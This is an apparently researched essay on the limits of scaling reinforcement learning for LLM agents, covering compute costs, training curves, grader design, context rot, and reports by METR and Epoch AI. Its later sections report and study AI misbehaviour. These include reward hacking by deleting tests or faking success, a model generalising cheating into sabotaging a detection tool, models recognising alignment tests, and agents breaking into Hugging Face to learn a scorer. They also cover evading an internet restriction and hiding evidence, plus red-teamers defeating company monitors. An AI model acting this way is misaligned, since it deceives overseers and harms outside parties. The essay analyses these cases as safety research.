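| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

DeepSeek was still near the top of this table when it trained R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 processor-hours for RL, 3.75% of what it had used for next-word prediction. A chart that Elon Musk's company xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that its model Grok 4 had already reached the third row.

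In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an earlier version of the essay from October 2025, Ord expected one more tenfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning before the end of cheap growth. By November he thought it might still grow by a factor of 10 or 100. After that, he argues, developers will have to get most further gains by using more computing power at inference, which users will pay for every time they run the model.

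Moving from one generation of GPT models to the next used to take about 100 times more computing power for next-word prediction. Ord estimates that RL would need a million times more to achieve the same improvement. Training such a model would take five data centres for every processor in Grok 4's data centre. He calls this an educated guess, and it compounds the uncertainty of the 10,000-fold estimate with that of older studies comparing training with inference.

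### Epoch AI's reply

The research organisation Epoch AI disputes how long these costs will last and how well anyone can measure them. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra inference is often a better use of computing power than extra RL on tasks a model can already solve by thinking for longer, and that much of the benefit of RL comes from making long reasoning productive. But it points out that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

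In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total price fell by less than the token count, by a factor of about three in eight months. That rate is equivalent to a factor of about five per year. Epoch AI estimates that prices across tasks fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an agent can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

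Part of this decline in prices may be an artefact of benchmarks, because developers often make cheap models by training them to imitate stronger ones, and Epoch AI concedes that such models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses. Falling prices also help people using existing abilities more than developers of the next model, who have to pay for RL at the frontier. They are therefore good evidence that inference won't remain expensive, but weaker evidence that RL can scale much further.

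Epoch AI's other objection applies to the 10,000-fold estimate. The estimate relies on a few points from charts whose original versions had no numbers on the horizontal axis, and it assumes that RL's efficiency is fixed. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in computing power. If the slope for RL in OpenAI's chart doubled, it would match the slope for inference, and the estimated increase would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. The experiments show that the slope can change with the training method, but they used far less computing power than o1 or o3, so they don't show that OpenAI could double its slope.

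### Whether training curves level off

A straight line on these charts can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 processor-hours measuring the shape of the curve. Most of their experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Every 100 updates, they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had held back from training, with 16 attempts at each. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

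R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computing power used so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. The model has made half of its possible gain when C equals C_mid, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For illustration, take a model that starts at 30% with a ceiling of 61% and a B of 1:

| Computing power | Success rate |
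|---|---|
| C_mid | 45.5% |
| 10 × C_mid | 58.2% |
| 100 × C_mid | 60.7% |

The last tenfold increase adds only 2.5 points. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of their longest run, and its predictions for the next 50,000 closely matched the results.

The ceiling depends on how the model is trained, so it is not a limit of RL itself. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final probabilities with higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Changes to the loss, the formula that turns scores into updates, also raised it substantially. Other popular adjustments, including a curriculum and the way GRPO scales its advantages, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so researchers who rely on small experiments can choose the wrong method.

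A larger model can start well below its performance ceiling even when a smaller model is close to its own. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since revised, reports that a much larger model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL computing power. Longer answers and larger batches of attempts also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress.

Researchers often cannot tell from a run whether a ceiling is near. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tried to fit the same S-shaped curve to runs of a feasible size and found that the data barely narrowed down where the ceiling was. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the S-curve with a line that rises by the same amount for every tenfold increase in computing power. They fitted both to the first 200 updates of two runs, where the fits were often almost identical, and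 then continued the runs to 350 updates. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while the run that also included programming problems levelled off.

Some curves level off within the range researchers have tested, and others do not. All of these experiments used problems that a model answers in a single response, and even there the predictions became less reliable for tasks unlike those in training. The experiments can't show where performance would level off for an agent that works for hours.

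### The time that long attempts take

With more processors, a developer can run more attempts at once, but no number of processors makes a single attempt finish sooner if each action has to wait for the result of the one before. RL also depends on a sequence of updates, because each one is meant to learn from what the improved model does next. If every update waits for a new batch of attempts, the minimum training time is the number of updates multiplied by the length of the longest attempts:

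| Length of an attempt | 100 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| 8 hours | 33 days | 11 months |
| 30 hours | 4 months | 3.4 years |

The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 updates. With eight-hour attempts, that many updates would take almost seven years. Attempt lengths here are the agent's running time, so a person may need much longer than eight hours to do the same task.

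The amount of text also grows. Khatri and colleagues' main setup uses 768 attempts per update, 16 at each of 48 problems. Zhang cites an average of 131,000 tokens per SWE-bench attempt. At that length, one update would take about 100 million tokens.

Developers can shorten the process by starting with short tasks and using long ones only for the last updates, as *KLong* does with its time limits. They can also make several updates from the same batch of attempts. If training waits for every attempt in a batch to finish, the slowest one delays the next update. For example, if 767 attempts finish within two hours and the last one takes eight, most of the processors sit idle for six hours.

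### Training without waiting

Asynchronous training removes most of this idle time by having some processors generate attempts continuously while others update the model. Khatri and colleagues compared two such arrangements. In one, the generators produce a whole batch, and the trainers then use it for up to eight updates. In the other, called PipelineRL, the trainers send new parameters to the generators after every update, even in the middle of an attempt. PipelineRL reached about the same ceiling with much less computing power, because its processors spent less time waiting.

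The risk is that the model learns from attempts by an older version of itself. Suppose the old version chose a command with a probability of 10% and the new one would choose it with 40%. Training methods correct for this by giving the command four times its usual weight. They usually cap such ratios, because a few very large ones would dominate the update. The correction also works token by token, so it doesn't fully account for the possibility that the new version might never have reached the situation in which the old one issued the command. This could matter more in a long attempt, where early actions affect the situations that come later, than in a single answer.

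Small errors in the ratios also harm training. The generators and trainers run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The higher numerical precision that raised the ceiling to 61% reduces this mismatch.

To limit staleness, the trainers in PipelineRL pause when they get too many updates ahead of the generators. Khatri and colleagues found that a limit of eight worked best. With eight-hour attempts, that limit allows about one update an hour, so 100 updates, including the wait for the first attempts, would take about four and a half days instead of 33. But their standard setup used single answers of at most about 14,000 tokens, and the best limit for an agent that changes files and runs programs may be lower. With a limit of two, the same training would take 17 days.

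### A teacher that scores every token

When a stronger model is available, training need not depend on the final score at all. In ordinary distillation, a small model (the student) imitates text written by a stronger one (the teacher). It gets a signal at every token, but only in situations that the teacher reached, which is the weakness of imitation that Ross and colleagues analysed. On-policy distillation keeps the dense signal and uses the student's own attempts:

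1. The student attempts the task.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token the student wrote.
3. The training procedure makes a token more probable if the teacher rated it as more likely than the student did, and less probable if the teacher rated it as less likely.

A common signal is the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. Suppose a student successfully fixes the date bug, and treat each of its actions as a single token:

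| Action | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the function that reads dates | 40% | 50% | +0.22 |
| Read an irrelevant file | 30% | 6% | −1.61 |
| Make the edit that fixes the crash | 10% | 60% | +1.79 |

In GRPO, if two of eight attempts succeed, all three actions would get +1.73. On-policy distillation discourages the pointless step even though the attempt succeeded, and it can encourage a good step in an attempt that failed. It also works on tasks where the student never succeeds. The teacher can score the first hour of an eight-hour attempt without waiting for the rest, so elapsed time limits training less.

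The method resembles DAgger, with a model in place of the expert, and it too mainly requires a teacher that is better than the student. The student learns to act like the teacher, so it gains little where the teacher is no better. The training signal measures agreement with the teacher rather than success on the task, and the teacher may judge badly in situations it would never have got into itself. The teacher also has to process every token of every attempt, which takes more computing power.

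The similarity between the teacher and student models probably matters as well. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained models on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, a smaller Qwen model lost fewer of its other abilities than Gemma did. They attribute this to the similarity between the two Qwen models. The experiment used ordinary imitation, so it is only indirect evidence about on-policy distillation.

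The developer of the most capable model has no better model to use as a teacher, but could still train several specialist models by RL and use them to teach a single general one. It would then need the large amounts of data and computing power that RL takes only once for each skill, and could pass on the results using much less.

### Forecasts of a slowdown and METR's report on Anthropic

If RL was the main source of recent gains and will soon become expensive to scale up, progress should slow. Forecasters who reasoned this way expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The most recent evidence goes against their forecasts, at least for one company.

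In April 2026 Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability. In the best-fitting trend, ability improved suddenly when reasoning models arrived, and those models improved two to three times as fast as others. This supports the view that RL caused the acceleration, but it doesn't show whether RL can sustain it.

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. For 11 weeks its researchers had access to company data on training, computing power and unreleased models. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the report's central findings, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they add that they would not be surprised if the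 true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, quotes METR as saying it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with much uncertainty. If the rate of progress doubled and AI provided 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

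These findings undermine the argument that poor returns on computing power mean slower progress overall. They suggest that Anthropic found ways to get more from the computing power it had, a possibility that Epoch AI raised and that a fixed slope leaves out. They don't refute Ord's estimate of how much extra computing power improves performance. They also don't settle his claim about inference, since newer models might reach higher scores partly by using more tokens.

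METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data or the computing power for training and experiments. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In exchange for access, METR had agreed that Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. The redactions also hide how much of the improvement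 came from RL rather than from next-word prediction.

METR has some independence from the companies it evaluates. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. According to thezvi, the result surprised METR's own team, so the researchers were probably not looking for an acceleration. The most striking numbers METR collected came from informal polls, in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence.

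The doubling depends on the choice of period and models. According to Infobae, METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that the company has not released.

Benchmark scores can rise faster without agents becoming more dependable, just as the 50% time horizon can lengthen without the 80% horizon lengthening. METR also cautions that the tasks in Anthropic's index have easily checked results, so the index may overstate how much the models have improved at other work.

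## Tasks that cannot be checked and rewards that can be gamed

The tasks in Anthropic's index have easily checked results because benchmarks and RL both need a score that a program can compute. A lot of valuable work has no such score. Even when a task has one, an agent may learn to score well without doing the task.

### What a usable score requires

Scoring has to be quick because training uses so many scores. Khatri and colleagues scored 768 attempts for every update. If a person took ten minutes to judge each attempt, one update would need 128 hours of judging, and 100 updates would take more than six years of full-time work.

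A score also has to arrive quickly. If it comes six months after the attempt, the developer has probably replaced the model that earned it.

Finally, the check has to be right most of the time. Suppose a pass earns a reward of 1, and the check fails 10% of good attempts and passes 10% of bad ones at random. A good attempt then earns 0.9 on average and a bad one 0.1. The gap is 20% smaller than a perfect check would give, but training still pushes the model in the right direction. Random errors like these do much less damage than errors the agent can learn to cause.

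Kinds of work differ greatly in how well they meet these requirements:

| Kind of work | Possible score | Time to get it | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a known answer | Comparison with the answer | Under a second | Wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer |
| Fixing a bug | Test suite | Seconds to hours | Faults that no test covers |
| Writing code that is easy to maintain | A reviewer's opinion, or the cost of later changes | Minutes for an opinion, months for the cost | Reviewers disagree, and later costs have many causes |
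| Choosing a research direction | Experts' opinion, or the eventual results | Hours for an opinion, years for the results | Luck, and what another direction would have produced |

Rewards are imperfect even for tasks whose answers are easy to check. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find out where the founder of a museum was born. The agent needs one passage that names the founder and another that gives the birthplace. An agent that finds only one of them and guesses correctly earns the same reward as an agent that finds both.

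Research directions are hard to score even if a developer is willing to wait for results. Suppose a good direction leads to a discovery 30% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time. If a team tries each once, the good direction does better in 27% of cases, the poor one does better in 7%, and they tie in the other 66%. A reward based on one result per direction would usually not show which was better.

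### METR's judgement tasks

Since reasoning models arrived, progress has been fastest where results are easy to check. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described this pattern in October 2025 in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Epoch AI adds that the three measures on which it found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

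METR's older tasks could not test this, because a program had to score them. In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues therefore included tasks that depend on judgement and bear on whether AI could automate AI research. Newsroom America describes two of them:

- **Designing evaluations.** Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In METR's wording, however, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".
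- **Scoring philosophical arguments.** Models had to judge the quality of arguments, and they did worse than people.

The two statements about evaluation design are compatible if a design can meet a minimum standard without being one a researcher would use. Together they describe a clear improvement from a low starting point, but it can't be converted into a doubling time because the steps on METR's scale have no fixed size. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

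The results also depend on who judges the work. METR's staff design evaluations themselves and know which ones they need, so a model might produce a competent design that they have no use for. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

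### A limit of the method or of the training tasks

Weak results on judgement tasks could mean that RL can't teach judgement, or that developers have so far trained mainly on other things. Programming is easier to check than philosophy, but developers have also given it far more attention.

Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, helps a little to separate the two explanations. It consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and Epoch AI did not find an acceleration on it even though a program scores the solutions. The models have to work without external tools, which recent RL training has not emphasised. This suggests that an automatic score is not enough if developers don't train on that kind of problem. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real acceleration.

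OpenAI's internal figures also show no close link between how easy a task is to check and how well its agents do it. The agents do much better at communication than at writing inference code, even though a developer can test the code.

The gap in scoring philosophical arguments looks more like a limit of present training tasks. A developer could pay experts to rate thousands of arguments and reward a model for predicting the ratings. The model would learn those experts' judgement, including their mistakes, but it would give a quick and repeatable score.

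RL itself is a larger part of the problem when the task is choosing research directions. The outcome of a choice takes years to emerge and depends heavily on luck, and a team can't go back and try the alternative under the same conditions. More training tasks of this kind would have the same defects. RL could still help indirectly, by training on small research questions that can be answered within hours, if the judgement learned there carries over to larger ones. METR's results don't show whether it does.

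### Substitutes for an automatic check

When no program can check the work, developers can train a reward model on people's preferences. They show people pairs of answers, A and B, and ask which is better. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and its training makes the following formula match people's choices as closely as possible:

probability that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

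If A's number is 1 higher than B's, the predicted probability is 73%, and if it is 3 higher, 95%. The reward model can then score millions of new answers without asking anyone. But as RL changes the model's answers, they may stop resembling the ones people compared, and the reward model's numbers for them are then extrapolations.

Another substitute is a model grader, a language model that reads the work and marks it. Without instructions, the grader has to infer what the developer values. A written rubric spells this out by dividing the mark among criteria. For the date bug, a rubric might give 40 points for fixing the crash and 20 each for leaving other code alone, explaining the change accurately and adding a test. An agent that doesn't fix the crash could still earn 60 points, so a developer might decide to give no points unless the crash is fixed.

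Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested how 16 language models apply such rubrics. The researchers edited records of coding sessions to include failures such as exposed passwords, unwanted deletions and ignored instructions. The models rated 2,904 records for severity on a scale from 1 to 10. They had different systematic biases, with some tending to judge more severely than others. The study was about monitoring agents, but a grader used in training does a very similar job.

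Some grader biases affect training much less than others. The table shows the marks that three graders gave to four attempts, with each attempt's GRPO advantage in brackets. One grader is fair, one takes two points off every attempt, and one adds four points for a confident summary, which only attempt A contains.

| Attempt | Fair grader | Severe grader | Grader swayed by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
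| A | 3 (−1.39) | 1 (−1.39) | 7 (+0.45) |
| B | 5 (−0.28) | 3 (−0.28) | 5 (−1.34) |
| C | 6 (+0.28) | 4 (+0.28) | 6 (−0.45) |
| D | 8 (+1.39) | 6 (+1.39) | 8 (+1.34) |

A grader's severity has no effect on training, because GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group. Severity would matter if the developer turned the marks into a pass or fail. With a pass mark of 5, the severe grader would pass only D. The grader that gives confident summaries higher marks is harmful in either case, because training makes the worst attempt more probable and makes later summaries more confident whether or not the work is good.

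Using several graders with different biases helps because an agent gains less from exploiting any one grader's biases. It doesn't protect against a weakness that all the graders share.

### How an agent learns to cheat

Reward hacking is possible even with the simple test for the date bug, which checks only that the program still runs when a date field is empty. The proper fix makes the program handle missing dates. An agent could also pass by:

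- discarding every record that has no date
- recognising the test's record and treating it as a special case
- changing or deleting the test
- ending the program with a success code before the test runs.

Discarding records might be an honest misunderstanding of the request, but deleting the test could hardly be. The score is 1 in every case.

Suppose one of eight attempts fixes the bug, three pass by deleting the test, and four fail. Each passing attempt has an advantage of +1 and each failed attempt has −1, so deleting the test gets a total of +3 and the real fix gets +1. The next group of attempts will probably contain more deleted tests, and the agent may stop looking for the bug before it has learned to find it.

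Long tasks make this worse, because honest successes are rare. Suppose that 2% of the attempts that would otherwise fail pass through a fault in the check:

| Honest success rate | Attempts that pass | Share of passes that are honest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 85% |
| 1% | 3% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% |

A fault in the reward hardly matters on an easy task, but when the agent can almost never do the task, nearly everything it learns comes from that fault. A shortcut also doesn't need to get longer as the task does. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes a 100-step repair 0.6% of the time, but if it tries to change the test instead, which takes three steps, it succeeds 86% of the time.

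### How often recent models cheat

How often a model reward hacks depends heavily on the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, June 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in about 30% of its attempts at the research problems in RE-Bench, but in only 0.7% of its attempts at a broader set of software tasks. METR thought this was probably because agents could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. A single rate for a model therefore means little unless we know what the model could see and change.

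Those figures come from an older generation of models, but in June 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol still cheated often enough to make its time horizon very uncertain.

There are opinions about reward gaming in the newest models but few published rates. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user meant, and that it often does more than the user asked for. One would expect this behavior from training against model graders, but his account is a commentator's impression and includes no controlled comparison with other models.

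Measured rates may also be too low. In work METR published in November 2026, investigating agents explored 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that behaves well when it detects an alignment test may behave differently in ordinary work.

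### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Anthropic found in 2025 that learning to cheat on tests can change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks. They then trained it by RL in some of the company's real coding environments, which they chose because those cheats worked there.

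At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, which the training had never rewarded. It cooperated with fictional attackers and reasoned about hiding its aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of an AI safety project, it tried 12% of the time to weaken a tool for detecting reward hacking.

One explanation is that the model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. The researchers tested this by changing the instructions during RL to say that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated at almost every opportunity, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The other misbehaviour therefore depended more on how the training presented cheating than on the cheating itself.

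The experiment shows that such spreading can happen, but it doesn't measure how often. Anthropic gave the model descriptions of the cheats and chose vulnerable environments, so the model was much more likely to learn to cheat than it would be in careful training.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In an investigation published in August, METR found that the agents seemed to have attacked the company mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

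Knowing how a scorer works can help an agent cheat, but it can also help an agent submit honest work in the right form. Seeking this knowledge is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than stealing an answer key would have been. It is still alarming that agents broke into another company's systems to get it.

RL could produce this behaviour. If understanding the scorer led to higher rewards in many different training tasks, training would make agents more likely to look for the scorer in new ones. METR's finding is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because an investigation of one incident can't show how the agents would have behaved after different training.

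### Longer tasks and less trustworthy results

More RL could let agents complete longer tasks while making each reported success less believable. Suppose further training changes the results of 100 attempts at some kind of task as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest successes | 40 | 55 |
| Passes through cheating | 2 | 20 |
| Reported success rate | 42% | 75% |
| Share of reported successes that are real | 95% | 73% |

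The agent is more capable after the extra training, but a user who accepts every success it reports now gets 15 more good results and 18 more bad ones. A user who might reasonably have skipped the checks before would be reckless to skip them now.

Longer tasks also take longer to check. A person can read a ten-line change in a few minutes, but a week's work could take a day to review, and a fault in it may depend on parts of the program that the reviewer doesn't know. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If an agent can alter the records of its own actions, a reviewer can't rely on those records.

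None of this is inevitable, because the numbers in the table hold only if training rewards cheating. A developer who repairs faulty checks could raise the number of honest successes without raising the other row. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke fewer rules in customer service than older ones did, despite much more RL. But the rules in their tests were clear, and the agents had little to gain by breaking them. The danger is greatest on tasks where the agent rarely succeeds honestly and close checking is impractical, and these are also the tasks where developers most want longer time horizons.

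### Countermeasures

Developers can make a check harder to exploit by testing more than the final result. Meng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching, and rewarded it only if the answer was correct and the supporting evidence was complete. They kept the correct answers in a separate evaluator. They also set limits on unsupported claims in the final answer and on attempts to read data reserved for the evaluator. Actions that led to either lost some credit, and the deduction changed during training to keep the agent within the limits.

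With step-level credit added, the model gave a correct and fully supported answer to 56.7% of questions on the HotpotQA benchmark and 36.8% on the harder MuSiQue, 4.9 and 5.8 percentage points more than with ordinary RL. Ordinary RL had the same kind of limits, so the gains are evidence for the credit method but don't show how much the limits contributed. Meng and colleagues also had three people judge each of 1,800 outputs, for a total of 5,400 judgements. That is practical for a final audit, but training at the scale used by Khatri and colleagues would use up 1,800 attempts in little more than two updates.

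People can instead check a random sample of attempts. Suppose they examine one passing attempt in ten and recognise every cheat. A cheating attempt keeps its reward of 1 nine times out of ten, so the penalty for being caught must be more than nine times the reward for cheating to lose on average. A penalty that large and rare makes the updates noisier. If people checked half the passing attempts, the penalty would only need to exceed the reward.

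Using a model to monitor every attempt is cheaper than using people, but if the monitor also decides rewards, training will make the cheating it can't detect more common. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts cheat successfully. If the monitor catches 90% of those and they earn nothing, the two it misses are still rewarded, and training reinforces their way of cheating. A developer can avoid this by keeping some monitors out of training and using them only to observe.

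Existing monitors also have weaknesses. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR had run a similar test at Anthropic in March and had also found several. The companies can fix the vulnerabilities these tests found, but the tests don't show how many remain.

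Anthropic's change to the instructions reduced the spread of misbehaviour but barely affected the cheating itself, so a user would still receive programs that pass tests without working. Such changes are best used with better checks.

Outside assessors are starting to examine the training itself. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company. One claim they will assess is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI has agreed to provide training data, intermediate versions of models and the systems that monitor them. Goodfire will monitor training runs by analysing what happens inside the models.

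OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi considers the assessors well chosen but says the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo Research's findings will be better evidence than the agreements.

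OpenAI also reports that the documented time its researchers spend on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with much of the growth coming after the Hugging Face incident. This figure measures effort, and the company has not reported a matching fall in the rate of reward hacking.

### Pauses in RL training

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some RL training because they were not confident that they could contain or control the agents. This limit is separate from weak scores and the price of computing power. RL on long tasks needs agents that run programs and use tools for hours, so the most useful training environments also give agents the most opportunities to do harm.

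OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says the company paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

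A two-week pause has little effect on the overall trend. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, stopping all progress for that long leaves them about 8% shorter than they would have been. An open-ended pause could shorten them far more, especially if it applied specifically to long tasks.

The September pause has ended at least in part. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and thezvi still called it the latest frontier model in *AI #197* on 4 December. OpenAI could hardly have tested and released an agent without running any of its most capable models with tools. The release doesn't show whether RL training has fully resumed, because OpenAI may have done much of the model's training before the pause.

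## Failures that come from context, memory and surrounding software

How much is lost by pausing RL training depends on how many failures RL could have prevented. An agent capable of every step in a task may still fail because it overlooks something in a long record, works from a summary that left out a detail, runs in software that deletes its reasoning, or starts with no memory of the previous job.

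### When the context fills up

On a long task, the context can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens of old commands, error messages and search results. Accuracy declines as the context grows, a problem researchers call "context rot".

Models may do worse on long inputs because they can't find the relevant line, but length can also do harm when they can find it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the facts at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. When they stretched multiple-choice problems to 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama 3.1 8B could recite the material word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers blocked the model from attending to the filler, so that only the distance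 between the facts and the question had changed.

The effect varied widely among larger models of the time. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o's score fell by 7 percentage points on school mathematics problems but did not fall on simple sums, while Gemini's score on the mathematics problems rose by 6 points. In the running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues, very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate for 100 turns when their history contained no errors. Length alone can therefore cause mistakes, but larger models now mostly avoid them on simple tasks.

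Agents' tasks are less simple. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, adapted 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and a course website into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same and increased the amount of data the agent had to read:

| Model | Context window | 8,000 tokens of data | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
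| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

Lack of space in the context window can't explain the whole decline, since Gemini's window was four times the size of the largest data set. Larger data sets also require more work. In one failed attempt, the agent read the first page of a shop's catalogue, which listed 100 of its more than 200 products, found none that matched, and stopped. A smaller catalogue would have fitted on that page.

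Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from the effect of the amount of text. Nine models did simple tasks of 2 to 32 operations, such as updating account balances. They did the same operations with either the full history or only a carried-over state and the most recent messages. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and 0.50 with the shortened one. The odds fell faster with less text, which suggests that length was not the main problem.

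Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the shortened version also removed the model's earlier work, so the model could no longer look back and correct the carried-over state if it was wrong. The results support only the weaker conclusion that cutting the context can do more harm than good, at least for these models, most of which were small or several generations old.

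Agents can also fail for reasons unrelated to a full context. In Vending-Bench, agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to the context filling up.

RL can give a model practice at using a long record, because attempts that overlook something important tend to fail. But that practice takes a lot of compute, and a single score doesn't show which line the model overlooked.

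### Stopping before the context is full

A long record can also lead an agent to stop too soon. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models on questions that require many web searches. On the BrowseComp benchmark, Qwen3.5 answered correctly in 35.0% of attempts. In another 53.4%, it gave up or gave a wrong answer while saying it was unsure, usually long before its context was full. Such endings were common among failed attempts even on questions the model usually answered correctly.

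The researchers used another model to label each step as progress or fruitless struggle. Among attempts of similar length, those with more struggle were generally more likely to end this way. Longer attempts were also generally more likely to do so than shorter ones with a similar share of struggle. Telling the model to continue had almost no effect. For GLM-4.7, the share of attempts that ended in these ways fell from 58.2% to 57.8%.

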